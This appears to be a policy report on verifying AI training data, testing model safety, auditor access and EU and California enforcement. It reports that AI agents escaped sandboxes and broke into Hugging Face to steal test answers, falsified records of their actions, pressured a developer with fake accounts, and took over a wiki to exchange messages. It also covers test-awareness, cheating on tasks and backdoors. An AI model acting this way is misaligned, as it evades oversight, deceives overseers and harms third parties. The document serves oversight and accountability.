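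Additions are harder to catch, because the verifier cannot test the model's memory of documents it doesn't know about. Re-running the training segment that contains them would expose them, but the verifier doesn't know which segment that is. If a developer hides extra data in one segment of 1,000, re-running 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions, including those that create backdoors or violate copyright. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist until the model generates it, and it requires the developer to show the verifier its most valuable secrets.

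*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records every update to the model instead of occasional checkpoints. Each entry in a signed log contains a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data, and the system immediately replays a random 1% of updates. Logging a model with 2.02 billion weights added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. The log can support claims that particular data was used in training or that it was not. Even if a developer publishes only the model's weights, outsiders can check that the developer kept a test set out of training.

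In the experiments, the system caught nearly all tampering on the scale that poisoning requires, but the researchers had spread the tampering evenly over the run. If a dishonest developer slipped 250 undeclared documents into 250 different updates, replaying 1% of the updates would catch at least one document about 92% of the time, but the chance would fall to 1% if all the documents were in a single update. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on its own machines. That may be reasonable for a university group, but it is a lot to assume about a leading AI company.

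These schemes catch lies, not ignorance. A poisoned page that the developer copied unwittingly is part of the declared data and passes every check.

### Cryptographic proofs and secure chips

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly on data it has committed to, without revealing the data or any other secrets to the verifier. Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is extremely slow. The largest fine-tuning proof that Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) survey in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* is for a model with 13 billion weights, fine-tuned with a light method called LoRA. Each training step took two to four minutes to prove, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a two-month pretraining run would take more than 160 years on the same chips.

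By contrast, if a note-taker company needed only a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 such steps, it could prove them in roughly one and a half to three days. Cryptography may therefore become useful for checking downstream developers well before it can check the base models they build on.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has "proof of training" in its title, but its method proves that a model achieves a certain score on text that an auditor chose after the developer had fixed the weights, not which data produced the model. It too works on models with up to 13 billion weights, with a proving time of 131 seconds for the main operations. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), written with the EU's disclosure rules in mind, offers a proof that a developer ran a membership test correctly. However, that test is one of the five that Duan and colleagues found close to guessing, and the proof doesn't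 make it more accurate.

Secure hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter (*Towards TEE-Certified DP*, 2026). It can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running inside. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that running a language model this way on Nvidia's B200 chips can reduce its speed by as little as 1% to 3%, but that the loss is 30% to 40% with standard settings. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business.

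Training is harder to seal because it spreads over many machines and kinds of chip. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers it impractical to train a large modern model entirely inside a sealed processor. It proposes that the developer record hashes during ordinary training and recompute selected parts inside the sealed processor afterwards. The checker must also trust the chip's maker and its design. *OVIG* (2026) calls attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary", since attackers can sometimes extract secrets through side effects such as timing. The risk is greater here than in most uses of these chips, because the company under inspection usually controls the machines.

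| Method | Largest language model shown (weights) | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference (Shi and colleagues) | 32 billion | Low for the simple tests | Unknown false-alarm rate on commercial models |
| Checkpoints and re-runs (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion, memory test only | 1.3% of training compute, plus re-runs | Misses small additions, and exposes all the developer's secrets |
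| Signed log (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time | Relies on a tamper-proof program on the developer's machines |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the training step | Far too slow for pretraining |

### Records, courts and insiders

An inspector with access to the developer's files can skip most of this. They can search the training data for a document, and read the crawler's logs, the contracts for purchased data and the code of the filters. Searching the data is a far more reliable way to check whether a document was used than any test of the model. It can also give good evidence that a document was not used, as the OLMo 2 search did, provided the files are the ones the developer used.

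An inspector still can't be sure the data is complete, because they see only what the developer hands over. They can partly check by comparing the number of tokens in the files with the number the model processed, which they can estimate from its size and training compute. If the model processed 15 trillion tokens and the files contain only 12 trillion, the developer has to explain the other 3 trillion, perhaps by showing that it used some data twice. This check could expose a large hidden source, but it would never reveal 250 hidden documents.

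Courts can obtain similar records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Discovery can reach internal messages that no disclosure template covers. But it begins only after somebody sues, is slow, and covers only what is relevant to the dispute. A copyright case might establish which novels a developer copied without covering medical recordings. The results may also stay confidential, in which case a note-taker company learns nothing from them. Plaintiffs also need some evidence to start with, and Zhang and colleagues note that those in existing lawsuits have typically shown passages they extracted from the model.

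A whistleblower may be the only person to reveal a dataset that appears in no official record. But regulators can't plan inspections around whistleblowers, and an engineer who worked on one part of the data may not know about the rest. Investigators would still want records to confirm a whistleblower's account.

A regulator could strengthen all of these ordinary methods at almost no cost by asking developers to hash their training files when training ends and deposit the hash, which reveals nothing about the contents. If an inspector or a court later demanded the data, they could tell at once whether the developer had produced the same files. The hash would not prove that the model was trained on exactly those files, but a dishonest developer would have to settle on its false account before it knew which documents anyone would ask about. A whistleblower would also have a definite record to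 contradict.

Inspectors would also need help reviewing so much data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a trusted AI system could review sensitive data and report only its conclusion, which would also protect trade secrets. The paper rates the feasibility as medium and expects development to take one to four years. It also warns that such systems must first become better at resisting jailbreaks, which data scraped from the web could easily contain.

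## Can anyone check how a model behaves?

An inspector could read all of a model's training data and still not know how the model would behave, so somebody has to test the model itself. The EU's rules for systemic-risk models depend on such tests, and so does a note-taker company with no other way to judge its supplier's model.

### What a safety evaluation measures

Some pre-release safety evaluations measure what a model can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Attackers could use the same skill, so the developer needs to know how strong it is before deciding who gets the model.

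Other evaluations measure what a model tends to do when nobody asks it to misbehave. Anthropic put its models in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

Testers also try to defeat a model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long its staff take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but the testers still found some way past every system's safeguards.

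An ability score shows only the minimum a model can do, because someone with more skill or better tools may get more out of it. A test of tendencies covers only the situations its designers thought of, and the jailbreak figure reflects only one team's efforts.

A score also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the way the company assigns models to risk categories "a function of vibes". He agrees with most of the decisions, including the one on biological weapons, but wants Anthropic to specify what result would have changed the biological weapons decision.

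### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a model fails on any given request with probability *p*, and the testers draw *n* independent requests from the same mix that real users send. The chance that the model passes every test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean run, the testers can ask how large *p* could be before such a run would have been surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%, so the limit is where

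$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and therefore

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that.

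| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

A popular model could therefore pass 3,000 tests and still fail 100,000 times a day. Those failures would be harmless if they were clumsy sentences but disastrous if they were wrong drug doses.

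Testing is much better at finding common flaws. At Whisper's fabrication rate of about 1.4%, a company that tested it on 300 audio snippets would have had roughly a 99% chance of seeing at least one fabrication, so even a small customer could have found this flaw.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. A developer could write 100 scenarios and word each one 30 ways to get 3,000 tests. But if the wording never changes whether the model fails a scenario, the extra versions add no information, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.1%.

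Random sampling also doesn't represent an attacker, who looks for requests that make the model misbehave. A model with a backdoor, like those of Hu and colleagues, could pass thousands of ordinary tests and then fail when someone used the trigger.

### When the model suspects a test

A test that finds no problems is informative only if the model behaves the same way in use, and a model that can recognise a test may not. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that the model did so in 96% of cases. This figure does not show that the model was convinced it was being tested, or that it acted differently as a result.

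Anthropic's own tests supported this. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and the company said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, Pogorelec reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published three months earlier, listed among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

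This could weaken the bound given by the rule of three. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests but suspects a test in 96% of them. Only the other 120 runs show what it does when it suspects nothing. If it never suspects a test in real use, and suspicion changes its behaviour, only those 120 count, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. If suspicion changes nothing, all 3,000 still count. The evaluator usually does not know which case is closer to the truth.

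The evidence here is thin and somewhat contradictory. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside test on a programming task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding a line to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only cut the rate from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used one task, so the exact numbers matter less than the contrast between the two versions.

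OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the evaluation measured moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model that misjudges a test's purpose may therefore look less safe than it is.

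Anthropic has also used tools that read its models' internal activity to look for unspoken suspicion that they are being tested. With these tools, reviewers linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the safety scores for the effect. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that awareness of tests in Chinese models also rose, from near zero to close to American levels within a few months.

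Bad behaviour in a test is still useful evidence even when the model thinks the situation is artificial. In 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

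AISI's researchers then repeated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, however the model reasons about simulations.

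Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement. Either could also explain the drop from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by running a task with and without hints that it is a test, or by comparing test results with real use, as OpenAI has begun to do routinely.

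### What outside testers need to see

Developers run most of these tests on their own models and choose what to publish. Outside testers can check the results, but how thoroughly they can do so depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the standard comparison of levels of access.

| Access | What the tester can use | What it adds | What it can miss |
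|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Proof that a failure exists | Rare failures, hidden triggers and the causes of a failure |
| Internal access ("white-box") | Weights and internal activity, and the ability to fine-tune | Stronger attacks and a search for hidden abilities | Decisions made during development |
| Company records ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, internal test results and details of how customers use the model | The source of a fault, and results the company left out | Whatever the company did not record or hand over |

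A tester who can only query a model cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. The difference matters to anyone who might use the model without that filter. The tester also cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or only refuses to provide it. Someone with internal access can remove the filter and fine-tune the model on a few examples to see whether the knowledge comes back.

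Internal access also makes the search for failures more efficient. With it, an algorithm can calculate how each small change to the input affects the model's calculations and work towards a successful attack instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. They also argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions. (The rule of three relies on the assumption that the tests are a fair sample of real use.) Understanding the model's internal workings could in principle provide evidence that a failure will not occur, but they concede that the methods are imperfect and do not yet scale to a full analysis of a large model.

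There is also a case for queries, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the minimum for an informative audit, partly because they test the specific system in question, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. It also describes the results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That view was reasonable in 2024 but is hard to defend for models that can recognise a test.

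Company records can reveal incidents that an outsider could not discover by testing the finished model. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of earlier test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission only in August, while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

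Records also protect against selective reporting. If a developer runs ten versions of an evaluation and publishes only the one with no failures, the rule of three does not give a valid bound on the failure rate. The other nine results would be in the internal log.

The usual objection to deeper access is that auditors might leak the model or its trade secrets. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools remotely without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already handle confidential records under contracts and laws that punish disclosure, and US law also restricts their conflicts of interest. Remote access still needs technical work, because a badly designed interface could let someone reconstruct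 the weights from its outputs.

### Who tests the leading models in 2026

AISI is the best-documented government tester. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has studied more than 30 leading systems, and it tests models before and after release. Its access has gone beyond sending queries to models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that, by September 2025, Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions never released to the public, and internal security information. The researchers also examined early safeguards while trying to defeat them, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

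As a government body, AISI can publish findings that a developer dislikes, as it did in its report on Mythos 5. But it relies on developers to submit their models. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI could still examine a model after release, but too late to change the safeguards it launched with. Two months later, AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release.

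METR mainly examines what models can do on their own, including how far they could automate AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, states that METR's tests were consistent with the company's view that the risk from automated research was low. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of the recent incidents. METR had access to transcripts, which is much more than the ability to query a model, but a developer that shares records voluntarily can stop.

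The US government evaluates leading models too, but its framework is secret, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough its tests are. Some other reviewers check only the documents that developers publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that system card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with those of OpenAI and Google to see how far a reader could verify them, but it did not test any model. Independent researchers such as peralice can test a model once it is on sale, usually only by querying it and on a small budget.

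The main weakness of this arrangement is therefore that even a tester that takes no money from a developer may need its permission to see the model. Audits under California's SB 813 are also optional for developers, but the tests recommended to the state in November 2026 would be compulsory. How much the testers learned would still depend on the access the law gave them. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers cannot interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used, so a law could at least require auditors to publish both.

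Testers need supervision too. AISI used to leave the internet connection on during its cyber tests as standard practice, but has stopped. The four incidents Anthropic found in its own records all involved evaluations built by one partner. A misconfiguration had connected these evaluations to the open internet. A law that required more tests of dangerous abilities would also need rules for running those tests safely.

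### What a passed test tells a product company

A good test report covers a particular version of a model, with particular safeguards and instructions, on particular tasks. A note-taker company's product may differ in all of these. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, share the same weights, but a result for one may not hold for the other. If the company has fine-tuned the model, the report may describe refusals that the product no longer makes, as happened with Seth and colleagues' clinical assistant.

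The product's users and data matter just as much. Suppose a developer tests a speech model on 3,000 recordings, only 30 of which have loud background noise, and finds no invented text. The upper bound on the rate of invented text is 0.1% for the whole set but nearly 10% for noisy recordings, because so few were tested. In an emergency department where 40% of consultations are noisy, the product could invent text in almost 4% of all consultations without contradicting the developer's result.

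Connecting a model to tools changes the consequences of its failures. When a base model makes a mistake in a test, the result is only wrong text. If the note-taker company lets the same model write directly to patients' records or order repeat prescriptions, the same mistake can put a false entry in a record or order the wrong drug. The upstream developer cannot test for this unless it knows what its customers have connected to the model, and critics of upstream rules are right that it often will not know.

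A failure that an upstream test uncovers is usually more useful to the company than a pass, because it shows what to try first, even though the product's own failure rate may differ. To make use of the results, it would need:

- the exact model version, the instructions and tools used in the test, and which safeguards were on;
- the number of tests and failures for each kind of input, instead of a single overall score;
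- the test questions and scoring rules, so that it can repeat the test on its own product;
- examples of the failures;
- any signs that the model recognised the test;
- notice when the developer changes the model.

A report that a model "passed" is hard to interpret without the number of tests and failures. No failures in 300 tests gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, while one failure in 3,000 gives a bound of about 0.16%, so the second result is stronger evidence of reliability despite the failure. Developers may train later models on published test questions, so an upstream developer could instead give the questions to customers in confidence, or supply a program that generates new ones.

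This information would help the company design its own test, but would not replace that test. Unlike the upstream developer, the company has a supply of real consultations. If patients agree and the company keeps the audio for long enough, it can draw a random sample each month and compare the notes with the recordings. This sample matches actual use, and there is no artificial test for the model to detect.

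The obstacle is labour. Checking 3,000 consultations at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, and even if every note is correct, the company can claim only that its error rate is probably below 0.1%. Nabla estimated that its tool had been used in 7 million visits, and at that scale a 0.1% error rate would mean up to 7,000 faulty notes. A small company could check 300 consultations in 50 hours, but if it found no errors, it could claim only that its rate is probably below 1%. That would be enough to catch a flaw as common as Whisper's, but a rare and serious one would probably reach patients before the company found it.

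## What happens when a developer does not comply?

A company that makes an AI note-taker can test its own product, but only a regulator or a court can make its supplier hand over documents, repair a model or disclose an accident. The EU has the fullest set of powers for this, and the European Commission has been able to use them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

### The EU's powers, in order

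Suppose a large developer refuses to tell the note-taker company where its model fails, although EU law entitles the company to know. The company can complain to the AI Office, and the Commission can then respond in five ways, each harsher than the last:

1. **Request information.** The Commission may ask for the developer's technical file and anything else it needs to assess compliance, under the power reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024).
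2. **Evaluate the model.** If the documents do not settle the matter, the Commission may test the model or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. **Order changes.** According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may tell the developer to meet its documentation duties, or to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has brought to light.
4. **Restrict the market.** It may limit the model's availability, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.
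5. **Fine the developer.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The second power provides much of the access that Casper and colleagues wanted for auditors. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do. When it appoints experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but shrinks an already small pool of qualified people, as Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

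A developer can often avoid the later steps by offering to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

The two limits on fines, €15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory pay €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, although fines have to be proportionate. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for developers that refuse to supply information or access, but the official text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the same 3% limit for them. Hiding evidence of a breach therefore does not lower the maximum fine.

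Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to act. Each step in its investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

The Commission can act much faster in an emergency. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. But it still needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law, and most base-model duties concern documents. The Commission could therefore punish a developer for concealing its model's tendency to invent medications, but not for the tendency alone.

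### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents base-model developers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their testing and security duties.

A week later the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission did not name them, but the regulatory news service MLex reports that they are in the US, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that some developers received no request because officials had already been talking to them closely, according to Nemko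 Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The lack of a request therefore doesn't show that the Commission is satisfied with a developer.

These letters come before any formal investigation, and the Commission does not appear to have used its harsher powers yet. This pace is not unusually slow. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, but it fined no one in the first year.

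The power to demand access may matter most, because requests had not always worked. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its new models. A Commission spokesman said officials would, if necessary, make sure they could see Mythos once their powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

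The European Commission also opened three channels for reporting breaches, described in its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). One is for whistleblowers who work with AI companies. Another is for downstream developers with complaints about the maker of their base model. The third takes complaints from anyone, but only about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model.

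The downstream channel suits the note-taker company. It would notice missing documentation before any official did, and if its complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear its views before dropping the case. The AI Office treats complaints as confidential, but a small company may still hesitate to report a supplier it can't easily replace, especially if few other customers could have found the fault.

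Staffing will limit how many of these leads officials can follow. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives Virkkunen's figures of more than 140 staff overall and more than 40 in the AI safety unit. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies on 31 July. Some of these counts may overlap. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office.

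Even on the higher staffing figures, the number of people in the safety unit is only slightly larger than the number of letters the Commission sent. The unit also has to test models and read incident reports. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people to supervise base models by 2030.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hardest early case for the EU's reporting rules came in July 2026, two weeks before the AI Office could enforce them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block this and put the models in a sandbox without internet access. The models found an unknown flaw in other software, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test answers.

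*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the public timeline. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own agents had carried out the attack. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, and others on an unreleased model. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports that OpenAI's agents numbered about 1,200, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Some of them falsified the records of what they had done.

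Developers of systemic-risk models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. It is unclear whether the break-in was one. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote that definition for finished products and never adapted it to base models. Only harm to property could plausibly fit the break-in, but LawAI notes that "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

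The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that also cover serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code of Practice covers them too, and gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report one. Neither document binds a court or settles whether the duty covers an unreleased model. LawAI argues that the incident fell within the law because Sol was involved, and that a useful report then had to cover the unreleased model too. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting anything.

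OpenAI did eventually tell the AI Office. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their models' break-ins before the news became public. Both statements can be true, since a confidential report to the Commission does not automatically reach members of Parliament. The officials did not say how long before the news broke they were told, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

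Other incidents from the same year suggest that developers do not report consistently.

| Incident | What happened | Did the AI Office receive a report? |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki, spring 2026 | OpenAI agents took over a disused site for two months and used it to exchange messages | Yes, but the Commission will not say when |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | OpenAI agents flooded a software library with hundreds of packages, some built to steal passwords | No |
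| Australian health portal, June 2026 | A breach of a government website | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI agents broke into the company's systems | Yes, before OpenAI's public statement |

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered the takeover of the wiki, and OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before confirming it on 5 September. The agents made about 18,000 posts there but caused no measurable damage, so it is unclear which reporting deadline applied, if any.

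A duty to report also does nothing when the developer has not noticed the incident. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* makes the related objection that "self-reporting by the party at fault is not verification". The public has a second account of the July break-in only because Hugging Face detected it independently. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records that the company had already told the police. A victim with weaker security might never have noticed the intrusion.

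LawAI proposes clarifying definitions and rewarding developers that report. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In aviation, people who report also receive protection from penalties. The AI Office could adopt a milder version by promising to monitor developers that report everything instead of punishing them. That seems sensible for near misses, because a regulator mostly wants to learn from them. It would be harder to defend if it let a developer avoid a fine for gross carelessness by reporting it promptly.

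The note-taker company learns nothing directly from this, because incident reports go to regulators, not customers. It would have learned from the news that GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped a sandbox. That information would be useful to the company before it connected the same model to patients' records.

### Would California have heard about it?

California's SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the laws of New York and Illinois define the term identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, meaning at least bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

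Arnold and Llerena conclude that the break-in arguably did not qualify. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may just have used every means available to solve their task. The condition about the test's purpose is probably met, because the test measured hacking skill and was not meant to provoke an escape. Greater catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to show, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. A developer would have to settle these questions before knowing whether to send a report, although the report is supposed to supply the facts needed to settle them.

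Another gap is that SB 53 covers only incidents involving a model above its compute threshold, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the unreleased model exceeded it. Even when the law requires a report, the developer can write just a few lines giving the date, a brief description of the incident, why it qualifies for reporting, and whether the model was in internal use. The state's emergency office can't use SB 53 to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

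LawAI recommends that California define reportable incidents by observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or attacking another company's computers, whether or not harm follows. It also recommends applying the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's models and letting the state question staff and examine systems. The governor has already ordered officials to propose a new definition that would cover cases like the Hugging Face incident.

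SB 53's penalties are small by European standards. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. A violation may also be hard to prove if the developer wrote itself a weak framework. But the law may be a stronger deterrent than the $1 million maximum alone, because penalties for several violations would add up and a public lawsuit would embarrass any company that sells to hospitals.

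Other authorities can use older laws. Alabama opened an investigation after the July incidents, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

### Fighting the rule in court

A developer that objects to a disclosure rule can also ask a court to strike it down. xAI, the maker of Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late 2025 over AB 2013, the state's training-data law (*xAI v. Bonta*).

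xAI's first main claim concerns trade secrets. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and a trade secret can count as property. In its complaint, quoted by Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI calls the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) finds one point in xAI's favour. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California passed it, so developers may reasonably have expected to keep their data secret. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published the required summaries without apparent harm, and xAI would have to show that its summary would reveal something that theirs did not.

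The second claim is about free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How strictly judges examine a law that compels speech depends on the kind of speech. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law closely fits that reason. California says the summaries are plain facts about a product, like many other required disclosures, so judges should apply a much more lenient test.

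In March 2026, district judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He held that the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He also criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

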